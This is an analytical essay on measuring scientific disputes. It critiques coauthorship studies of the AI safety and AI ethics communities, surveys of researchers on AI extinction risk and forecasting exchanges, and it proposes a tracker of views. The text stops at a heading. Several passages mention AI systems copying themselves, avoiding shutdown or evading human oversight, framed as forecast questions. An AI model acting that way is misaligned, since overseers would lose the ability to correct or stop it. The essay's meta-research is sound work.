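Criticism of a claim can increase without the question reopening. Between about 1985 and 1995, prominent physicists attacked Weber's papers in leading journals after years of mostly ignoring them. Collins attributes this partly to concern over funding for LIGO, a planned gravitational wave detector, and to fear that members of Congress would get the wrong impression. A count of negative citations would have suggested a revived dispute, although Weber had not regained the support of most physicists. New support from researchers with no earlier ties to the dissenters is a better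 sign that a question has reopened.

By that standard, cold fusion is a doubtful case. The Department of Energy reviewed it again in 2004, and a third of the 18 reviewers were at least somewhat convinced by the evidence for nuclear reactions. Messinger and colleagues also point to recent government funding in the United States and the European Union. The funding shows that some outsiders think the question deserves more work, which is a much weaker position than accepting the original claim.

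### What people could have known at the time

*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) distinguishes *offline* change-point methods, which analyse a complete series, from *online* methods, which process data as they arrive and try to detect a change with little delay. Waiting generally makes the result more accurate, according to *A Review of Changepoint Detection Models* (2019). Historians can wait for the complete series, which was not possible for anyone who had to act during the dispute.

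A researcher can see what people could have known each year by repeating the analysis with only the data available at that year's end. The table below shows the results for the worked series. The last column shows how often the same values, shuffled into random order, would divide into two levels at least as cleanly.

| Data available through | New level starts in | Random orders that divide as cleanly |
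|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | Year 4 | 83% |
| Year 5 | Year 5 | 40% |
| Year 6 | Year 5 | 13% |
| Year 7 | Year 5 | 6% |
| Year 8 | Year 5 | 3% |
| Year 10 | Year 5 | 1% |

The method gives the right year as soon as the drop happens, but the result could easily be chance then. The change becomes clear by the usual 5% standard only with the data from year 8, which is also when the threshold rule confirms it. An author who called the question open in year 6 was therefore not ignoring a visible consensus. The true delay would be longer, because databases take time to add new papers and because anyone who ran this test every year would need a stricter standard than 5% to avoid false alarms.

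## Measuring the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, and many of them worry about catastrophes that more capable systems could cause. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that existing systems cause, such as biased hiring decisions and invasive surveillance. The two communities argue mainly about priorities. Some ethics researchers believe that warnings about human extinction draw money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. On the other side, engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague to build into a system. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call these the "distraction" and "scoping" arguments. They suspect that both arguments help keep the communities apart, and they use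 co-authorship to measure that separation.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conference series, published from 2020 to 2025. Most of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three specialize in safety or ethics. The researchers listed 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "predictive policing". At least one keyword appeared in 11,831 papers. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts of these papers, and kept the 6,442 whose main topic was AI safety or AI ethics.

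Each paper received a score:

score = safety keywords matched / all keywords matched.

A paper that matches three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A paper that scores 1 is a safety paper, one that scores 0 is an ethics paper, and one that scores anything in between is mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

| | Safety only | Mixed | Ethics only |
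|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 609 (9.5%) | 2,959 (45.9%) |
| All authors | 9,634 (46.5%) | 3,792 (18.3%) | 7,264 (35.1%) |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |

They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written together. *Homophily*, the share of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1%. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% led to another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. Chains of at most five coauthorship links connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. Roytburg and Miller published the study in a conference proceedings in July 2026 with the same results.

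### What chance would give

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". This can't be right, because half of the authors in the network are mixed. By their definitions, safety-only and ethics-only authors have published in just one of the two fields, so a safety-only author can never have written a paper with an ethics-only author. Yet about 17% of the links cross between the fields. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have counted mixed authors on one side or the other, but they give no rule for this.

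Their three percentages are enough to roughly reconstruct the calculation. Suppose it put every author in one of two groups, with 46.9% of links within safety, 36.2% within ethics and 16.9% between them. Then homophily is 83.1%, the safety figure is 46.9 / (46.9 + 16.9), or 73.5%, and the ethics figure is 36.2 / (36.2 + 16.9), or 68.2%. All three match the published numbers, so the calculation evidently had no mixed group.

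Roytburg and Miller report that the difference from chance is statistically significant but do not give the value expected by chance, which can be calculated from the same reconstruction. Safety authors have about 55% of the link ends and ethics authors about 45%, so random links would join members of the same group 0.55² + 0.45², or about 51%, of the time. The observed share exceeds this by about 0.33, which is the modularity of this two-way division and slightly below the 0.357 for the two triangles joined by one link.

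Even 51% is too low a baseline, because coauthors get part of their label from the paper they share. This would happen even if every author had two papers and a coin toss decided whether each paper was about safety or ethics. If two authors share a safety paper but not their other paper, each one's other paper has a 50% chance of also being about safety. If it is about ethics, the author is mixed and gets either label with equal probability. Each author therefore has a 75% chance of the safety label, and the two have the same label 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), although nobody chose a coauthor by field. Shuffling the fields among papers and then recomputing the authors' labels would correct for this, but shuffling the labels among authors doesn't.

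The gap between 62.5% and 83.1% is still large, so the separation is probably real, but it may not come from disagreement. Coauthorship was about as divided in the salt dispute, where the groups had reached opposite conclusions about one claim. AI safety and AI ethics researchers differ in the subjects they write about, and cardiologists and dermatologists would probably also score high on such a test for that reason.

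Where researchers publish may also explain some of the separation. Two of the 12 conference series, FAccT and AIES, focus on the ethics and social effects of AI. They published 1,349 of the papers, which could make up as much as 46% of the ethics-only group. These conferences attract lawyers, philosophers and social scientists who might seldom publish at a machine learning conference on any subject. Recalculating homophily using only the 2,156 papers from language processing conferences, where both groups submit work to the same places, would help test this explanation. If homophily fell sharply, much of the divide would be between disciplines.

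The labels are also uncertain. Two people checked 120 of the language model's decisions about which papers belong in the study and agreed closely with it, but this check didn't cover the keywords used to assign papers to a field. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which any ethics paper might use, and "AI transparency", while the ethics list includes "transparency". In a test on 225 papers, the ethics keywords wrongly flagged 56% of the papers that weren't about ethics, and the safety keywords wrongly flagged 41% of those that weren't about safety. With lists this loose, it is hard to see why only 9.5% of the final papers matched both.

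Some of the mixed authors may therefore have just used a stray word. But if mixed papers were spread at random, an author with two papers would have only an 18% chance of having written one, so mixed papers alone probably don't account for the 51%. Many of these authors must have written at least one safety paper and one ethics paper. This overlap is the study's best evidence against two closed communities, and a headline figure based on two groups leaves it out.

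### Bridges between the fields

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. With shuffled labels, however, the figure is already 52.9%. For the top 5%, it is 88.1% in the real network and 86.4% with shuffled labels. The differences are statistically significant, but nearly all of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone to everyone else. (The abstract attributes the 5% result to papers, but the table is about authors.)

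Roytburg and Miller then removed the best-connected authors to see whether the bridges would collapse. After 100 removals, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero, which they interpret as extreme fragility. But 1% of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, who had evidently all been removed by then, and the share also fell to zero in both kinds of randomized network. They write that the real network decays much faster than the randomized ones, but their table shows the opposite. For the top 5%, removing 200 authors lowered the share by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with randomized links.

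A different result supports their argument better. Homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7% when they removed the 400 best-connected authors, so these people had a disproportionate share of the links between fields. Some of this concentration would be expected anyway, because someone with 30 papers has had more chances to write about both subjects than someone with two.

The five-step result has a similar weakness. The appendix gives the share of pairs connected within three, five and seven steps:

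| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

An ethics author is more likely to be connected within five steps to a given safety author than to another ethics author. The main contrast is that safety authors are closely connected to one another, while ethics authors are not. By seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field is no longer statistically significant.

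The chance value of 21.5% also looks too high. If the labels were shuffled only among the safety-only and ethics-only authors, the expected value would be the average over all pairs of these authors, about 18.6%. The higher value probably comes from including mixed authors in the shuffle, since they tend to have more papers and therefore more links. Cross-field pairs fall less than two percentage points below 18.6%, compared with nearly five below 21.5%.

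### Separation over time

Roytburg and Miller call the schism "growing", but they put all six years into one network, so their study, like the one on salt, can't show whether the groups are moving apart. Measuring that would require a separate network for each time window, each with its own chance value. The windows would have to be fairly wide, because they found only 510 papers for 2020, compared with 1,871 for 2024, and the 1,275 for 2025 don't include two of the largest conferences, whose proceedings weren't available yet.

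Coauthorship is an imperfect guide to polarization. Researchers who disagree about whether AI threatens human survival can still write a paper together on explaining a model's decisions. It is also possible for researchers to agree about everything and never work together.

The only trend available so far, based on the wording of papers, points towards convergence. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers, the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018, with 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. They used software to represent the meaning of each title and abstract as a list of numbers, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two fields for each year. The similarity rose over time, mainly because safety papers became more like the average ethics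 paper.

Both fields now write about language models, which would make their abstracts more alike even if safety researchers had moved no closer to the ethics researchers' views. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention another possible explanation, that authors increasingly write with AI tools and their prose is becoming more uniform.

### Silence and open conflict

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also looked at what papers in one field write about the other, which is closer to measuring disagreement. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the 3,536 papers with full texts available and give each two scores from 1 to 4. One was for how directly it engages with the other field's positions or with the tension between the fields. The other was for how far it combines their concerns. The scores sorted the papers into four groups:

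| Group | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement: does not address the other field's positions in substance | 3,373 | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence: acknowledges the other field but keeps to its own agenda | 72 | 2.0% |
| Critical bridging: looks for common ground while stating the differences | 59 | 1.7% |
| Radical confrontation: tries to discredit the other field | 32 | 0.9% |

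Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, which the scores can't detect. A paper on making image classifiers robust to noise gets the lowest engagement score because racial bias in hiring is outside its topic. Most of the 95.4% is probably such ordinary specialization, so the figure is not a good measure of hostility.

Open confrontation is rare in both fields but about four times as common in ethics papers (1.5%) as in safety papers (0.3%). The counts are small (roughly 26 papers against 6), but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. Ethics researchers may be more critical, but it may also be that FAccT and AIES welcome papers criticizing other researchers' priorities, while safety researchers criticize each other on forums and social media, which the study leaves out.

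Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers both work on interpretability (explaining how AI systems reach their outputs), flawed benchmarks, governance and malicious use, among other problems. Their goals often differ. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations that let people understand and challenge a decision, while safety researchers want to find faults inside a model before it fails. As with the shared topics in the HIV/AIDS study, interpretability would be a good place to search for opposing camps, but someone would still have to find a claim that one side accepts and the other rejects.

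### What the maps leave out

A map of conference papers misses a large part of AI safety research. *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022), the first attempt to map the field, compared 707 arXiv preprints with 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers publish and discuss their work. It used software to sort the material into five clusters and found that theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. A search of conferences alone would therefore miss most of the theory, including many of the arguments about whether advanced AI is likely to escape human control.

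Leaving out forums and preprints can change what the field appears to be about. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of mainly peer-reviewed work, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They screened 2,666 search results and 117 papers found through the references of influential work, and kept 383. The largest group of these papers was about noisy data and outliers, and they concluded that AI safety covers a far wider range of concerns than existential risk.

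That is true of the literature they collected, but the result is partly due to their search terms. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics and engineering, and one of their clusters includes methods such as support vector machines, which long predate the current debate. They also acknowledge that their sample excludes forum posts and most preprints, where one would expect more about existential risk. A researcher who started from the Alignment Forum could easily reach the opposite conclusion about what the field mainly studies.

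Two other maps select papers in different ways. *What holds AI safety together?* is a forum post by social science PhD students, who hand-picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 to represent what practitioners consider the canon. More than 95% of the 1,815 authors belong to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% of authors have more than one affiliation across these papers, but they make up over 60% of the authors who most often lie on the shortest paths between others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more papers than any other institution but were less central than the leading universities.

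Readers objected that 200 papers were too few and suggested adding work from research fellowship programs, one of which had about 185 papers. One reader suspected that universities look central because these programs borrow mentors from them. The students replied that they would check this, and that fellows may also list their university as their affiliation. Roytburg and Miller could use one technique from the post, which gives each link less weight when a paper has many authors. Without this weighting, a single paper with 50 authors adds 1,225 links, so a handful of large papers can dominate a homophily score.

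Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*, instead select papers by institution. They took 1,178 papers about risk and reliability from a set of 9,439 on generative AI, and compared those from leading AI companies with those from leading universities. This is a sensible way to study differences between industry and academia, but it leaves out small nonprofit groups and independent researchers.

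| Map | Material | What it mainly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *Researching Alignment Research* | Preprints and forum posts to 2022 | Everything since, including most work on current language models |
| *AI Safety for Everyone* | 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers to November 2023 | Most preprints, forum posts, newer company research |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 conference papers, 2020–2025 | Preprints, journals, forum posts, company reports |
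| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,555 papers, including safety preprints, to July 2025 | Forum posts, ethics work outside two conferences |
| *What holds AI safety together?* | 200 hand-picked papers, 2015–2025 | Less prominent safety work, all work chosen only for its ethics content |
| Strauss and colleagues | 1,178 papers, January 2020 to March 2025 | Work from less influential institutions |

Roytburg and Miller exclude preprints partly because many later appear as conference papers and would be counted twice. Keeping one record per study would prevent this. The omission probably makes the divide look smaller than it is, because safety researchers who publish only on forums or through companies seem less likely than academics to have coauthors in ethics. Nobody has tested this, and omitting company reports with long author lists could have the opposite effect if those lists include staff from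 both fields.

### What a cue-phrase search could detect

Computer scientists rarely write cue phrases, and this is the main obstacle to using them to find out whether the two fields are arguing more than they used to. In the large search described earlier, 0.06% of citing sentences in mathematics and computer science matched a cue phrase, and the average paper in the whole collection had just over 30 citing sentences. At those rates, Roytburg and Miller's 6,442 papers would contain about 196,000 citing sentences and yield about 118 matches, or 20 a year.

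Counts this small vary a lot by chance. If two years each have an expected count of 20, the difference between their counts has a standard deviation of √(20 + 20), or about 6.3. The counts would have to differ by about 12, or roughly 60% of the yearly average, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A rise from 14 matches to 26 would be borderline.

The actual number of papers per year is less even than that. With 510 papers, 2020 would yield about 9 matches, while 2024 would yield about 34 at the same rate. The rate in 2024 would have to be about double the rate in 2020 for the difference to stand out from chance. Comparing 2020–2022 with 2023–2025 would make an increase of about 50% detectable, but it would leave only two points from which to judge a trend.

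All of this assumes that the 0.06% rate applies, but that rate comes from journal articles published between 2000 and 2015, and recent conference papers may well differ. Many ethics papers read more like social science, where the rate was 0.61%. If the ethics-only papers matched at that rate and the rest at 0.06%, there would be about 610 matches, or 100 a year, and a difference of 28% between two average years would be enough. Running the search on a single year would show which estimate is closer.

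More matches might not provide more evidence about the divide, because most would probably concern disputes within one field, such as which definition of fairness to use. If a tenth of the 118 were disputes between the two fields, there would be two a year. False matches would also be common, because "debate" is the name of a safety technique in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and both fields study conflicts between values or goals.

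A better approach would be to read every citation between the two fields, or the 163 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh placed outside the disengaged group. Readers could code each paper's position on a specific claim, such as "Research on extinction risk has reduced funding for work on present harms". This would separate people who reject the claim from people who have never considered it, which none of the maps does. But even if all 163 papers addressed that claim and had appeared since 2018, there would be only about 20 a year, so the yearly shares would be nearly as noisy as the cue-phrase counts.

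## Measuring whether views on AI risk converge or polarize

Papers are a poor record of the dispute over whether advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Much of the argument takes place on forums and in open letters, company documents, interviews and the press. Many papers on AI safety also take no position on how large the danger is. Adding other sources helps, but each one overrepresents some people and leaves out others.

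| Source | What it records | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Results, and sometimes a position | People who think the risk isn't worth a paper |
| Forum posts | Detailed arguments | People outside the forum's community |
| Open letters | Agreement with one text | Everyone who refused, objected to the wording or never saw it |
| Company documents | The official position | Employees who disagree |
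| Interviews | Views explained at length | People whom hosts don't invite |
| News and social media | Views that attract attention | People with moderate or uncertain views |

In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the signatures as evidence of a "broad consensus" that catastrophe is a significant threat, although they can't show how many others would have refused to sign. It also cites warnings by company leaders and a survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while the other 62% gave a lower chance.

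Published estimates of "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability of an AI catastrophe, have a similar problem because people with strong views are probably more likely to announce a number. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports figures drawn from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI, ranging from 0% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who both write about AI safety). Event audiences are also self-selected. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an event at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 averaged 16.2%.

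Even within one source, the mix of documents matters. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) tracks how often 75 concepts appear each year in OpenAI's publications and finds different patterns in formal reports and web articles. If a company published more web articles one year, its apparent priorities could change without anyone there changing their mind.

### What text analyses have found

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the reasoning behind each, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and had the models judge whether one person could hold both.

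| Topic | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Neutral | Pairs that truly conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 87 | 106 | 16 | 82.0% |
| Jobs | 66 | 36 | 18 | 36.9% |
| Human relationships | 36 | 29 | 33 | 25.7% |

This test is useful because optimists and pessimists about jobs often made compatible claims. Their claims about existential risk were usually incompatible, and few speakers were neutral. The balance of 106 to 87 means little because the host chose the guests, and a guest who stated five conclusions appears in five times as many pairs as a guest who stated one. The models also had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. Two people checked the extracted reasoning for a sample of thirty speakers.

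Koçak and colleagues found that the speakers disagreed about existential risk mainly because their forecasts and their beliefs about causes differed. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly dangerous capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. This is encouraging for anyone tracking the dispute, because events can test some forecasts.

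Studies of tone are less informative, because someone who fears extinction and someone who is tired of hearing about it might both write a negative post. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) classified social media posts with a language model and found that 62.2% of those about long-term and existential risk were negative, compared with 83.0% of those about misinformation and deepfakes. The study adjusts its trends for changes in the mix of sources, but still finds several of them unstable.

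*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes how Fast and Horvitz analyzed 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better health care. One person can hold both views, so this isn't evidence of two camps.

Language models' own opinions may also affect their coding. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models, given the researchers' survey question, produced an estimate twice the researchers' median of 5%. The study didn't test whether this difference affects how models classify other people's writing, but the possibility is another reason to require a model to give the supporting passage for every label.

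### Surveys of AI researchers

Asking people directly avoids many of these problems. The research group AI Impacts surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results from 2022 (738 participants) and 2023 (2,778 participants) and compares them with those from 2016. The paper's 2024 preprint also gives the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average.

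| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The same, mean | – | 14% | 9% |
| Chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, median | – | 5% | 5% |
| The same, mean | – | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| The same, standard deviation (percentage points) | – | 22.1 | 23.0 |
| Want society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

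Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' answers to one question showed less worry, while their answers to another showed no change. The evidence on change is weaker for the extinction question, because only 149 people answered it in 2022 and their mean is uncertain by about 3.5 percentage points either way. Still, nothing in these answers suggests that opinions on extinction were converging. Researchers did move towards agreement that safety research deserves more priority, mostly between 2016 and 2022, even though they remained far apart on how likely disaster is.

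The steady median of 5% can hide changes in people's answers. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay the same while many answers change, and then jump. In 2023, 47% of those who got the extinction question in the table answered 10% or more, and the median was 5%. When another version specified that the cause would be human inability to control AI, 51% answered 10% or more, and the median was 10%, although the two sets of answers were similar.

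A narrower confidence interval can also look like convergence. Grace and colleagues plotted forecasts of when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the confidence interval around the average was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. They explain that it narrowed because the sample was larger. Quadrupling a sample halves the uncertainty about the average even if the individual answers stay just as far apart.

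About 15% of the people contacted for the 2023 survey took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the headline figure of 5%, and researchers concerned about AI risk may have been more willing to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, that about 95% of those who started the survey reached the end, and that people who had given the subject little thought also had a median of 5%. This defends the median well but the mean less well, since those who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers.

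Wording is a bigger problem. In one experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. Grace says nobody seems to have repeated this result. In any case, a comparison over time should use the same wording in every survey, as AI Impacts mostly does. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon.

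### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

Surveys show how opinions differ, but not whether discussion would bring them closer. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records, discussed threats to humanity for four months. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

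The Forecasting Research Institute followed this up in April and May 2023 with an exchange about AI alone, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Skeptics |
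|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI exceeds human performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes at least one of a wider set of severe harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The gap in the main forecast shrank by about five percentage points, but many participants didn't attribute their changes to the discussion. Some narrowing was likely anyway, because the institute recruited people who disagreed strongly, and some had probably given a more extreme number than they would have on another day. The small change is not obviously a failure. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, while 24% reported no shift and 41% gave more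 complicated answers.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best cruxes due to be resolved by 2030 was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expects the answer to a top crux like this to close only about 5% of the gap.

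The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel tracks the same people over time. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), participants predicted how much AI will affect society by 2040, nine months after first answering the same question. On the scale they used, level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

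| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64, so whether opinions converged depends on which groups are compared. The question also concerns AI's impact rather than its danger, and someone who expects AI to transform society may expect the change to be beneficial.

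### Are there two camps?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. Field concludes that experts have two worldviews. Some see AI as a controllable tool, think the risks are overstated and expect people to be able to switch off a misbehaving system. Others see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

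The evidence for two worldviews is that the beliefs within each correlate, but they would also correlate if opinions ran along a single scale from relaxed to worried, with most people in between. In Field's survey, agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 3.13 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.19. If everyone had chosen either 1 or 5, the standard deviation would have been about 2. At least a fifth of respondents combined the two outlooks, since 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. *The Economics of p(doom)* nonetheless cites the survey as identifying "two polarized camps".

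Field also found that people who knew more AI safety concepts were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that unfamiliarity causes some of the skepticism, but people who doubt the risk may have less reason to read about it. When Field randomly assigned participants a short passage to read, their opinions barely changed, though one passage is a weak test. The comparisons by profession are even weaker evidence, because the averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh and so evidently come from only seven people.

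### Spread, peaks and gaps

"Polarization" can refer to at least three properties of a set of opinions, and each needs its own measure. *Spread* is how far opinions lie from the average, usually given as the standard deviation. *Two-peakedness* is how far they gather around two separate values. One common score for it is

two-peakedness = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis,

where skewness and kurtosis are the averages of the third and fourth powers of each opinion's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. A bell curve scores 0.33, and an even split between two values scores 1. The *gap* between groups is the difference between their averages. The groups must be defined by something other than the opinion itself, such as profession.

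Suppose 50 safety researchers and 50 other AI researchers rate their agreement with a claim from 1 to 5 each year.

| Year | Answers of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Spread | Two-peakedness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 1.41 | 0.59 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0, 50, 0, 50, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0, 50, 0, 50, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.4 |

By year 2, every safety researcher answers 4 and everyone else answers 2, with nobody in the middle. The spread is still 29% lower than in year 1, so on its own it would suggest convergence. In year 3, the number of people giving each answer is unchanged, but 20 people from each profession have switched answers, so the division no longer follows profession. Reporting only one of these measures would miss much of what happened.

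The two-peakedness score is seriously flawed because it equals 1 whenever people give only two different answers, even if 99 people say 5% and one says 50%. Looking at a chart of the answers as well is therefore essential.

Probabilities cause another difficulty, because the gap between two forecasts can shrink on one scale and grow on another. In the institute's exchange, the gap between the concerned and skeptical forecasts fell from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, and the ratio between them fell from 250 to 167. If the skeptical forecast had instead dropped to 0.01%, the gap in percentage points would still have narrowed, but the ratio would have risen to 2,000. A tracker should report both measures.

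### Newcomers

Suppose 100 people write about AI risk, and 50 of them are concerned. Then 100 more people start writing, 80 of them concerned. The concerned share rises from 50% to 65% (130 of 200), and the chance that two randomly chosen writers disagree falls from about 50% to 46%. The literature appears to be converging, even if none of the writers has changed their mind.

As with the seemingly settled disputes described earlier, the way to account for turnover is to report continuing authors and newcomers separately. AI Impacts draws a new sample each round, so a shift in its results could come from persuasion or from changes in who publishes at the conferences. The forecasting panel can be used to separate the two because some people answered in both years. The averages rose only slightly, but among the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by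 more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

Following the same people also makes changes easier to detect. Suppose 300 people are surveyed each year, and the share who are concerned rises from 50% to 55%. With a different sample each year, the uncertainty in the change is about eight percentage points either way, so the rise could easily be due to chance. But if the same 300 people answered both times, and 25 became concerned while 10 stopped being concerned, the uncertainty would be only about four points, and the rise would be unlikely to be due to chance.

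### A workable tracker

A tracker needs a few claims that are precise enough for people to agree on whether an author accepts them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) shows that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk loosely, sometimes as synonyms. AI Impacts likewise acknowledges that its phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" leaves unclear how much of the estimate is for literal extinction. These six claims would cover much of the dispute:

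| Claim | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, AI will complete 80% of software tasks that take an expert 100 hours | Speed of progress |
| By the end of 2030, METR or a similar group will find an AI system that can copy itself and avoid shutdown unaided | Could change minds on both sides |
| By the end of 2030, independent tests of the newest leading models will find no attempts to evade human oversight | Success of safety research |
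| By the end of 2035, most members of a fixed expert panel will agree that AI matches skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work | Arrival of very general AI |
| By the end of 2035, a single incident caused by an AI system acting against its developer's instructions will kill at least 1,000 people | Serious harm short of extinction |
| By 2100, AI will cause human extinction | The central claim, recorded mainly as a probability |

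The researcher then chooses about 300 authors from conferences, journals, forums and companies before reading their views. Each year, an assistant or language model collects everything these authors publish on the claims, keeping papers, forum posts, company documents, interviews and open letters as separate series. The researcher records each position as stated, using the coding procedure described earlier, and records any number an author gives along with the exact question it answers. An author who writes nothing about a claim that year counts as silent, because assuming they still hold last year's view would hide changes. New authors can join each year as a separate group.

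A short confidential survey of the same authors would also capture views they haven't stated in print. Suppose 60 of the 300 state a position in print and 45 of them (75%) are concerned. If the survey finds that 40% of the other 240 are concerned, the figure for the whole group is only 47% (141 of 300). Authors who don't answer remain a problem, but the researcher at least knows who they are and what they have published.

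Including some conditional questions would help, because the answers can show whether two people disagree about what AI will be able to do or about what would happen as a result. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters what they would expect to happen if AI systems achieved various hypothetical results.

Views on a claim would count as converging if the same authors and the main groups both moved closer together while the claim's wording stayed the same, and the survey showed the same pattern. They would count as polarizing if those authors clustered around two opposing answers or the groups moved apart, even if the overall spread fell. If a growing share of authors said nothing about the claim while the rest changed little, that would suggest that authors had moved on to other subjects.

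Changing the question can also look like convergence. In the institute's exchange, the two sides' final forecasts were 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, but 40% and 30% for a wider range of harms over 1,000 years. If one survey used the first question and the next used the second, the disagreement would seem to have almost vanished, even though the same people gave both sets of forecasts during the same project.

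### When AI overtakes the claims

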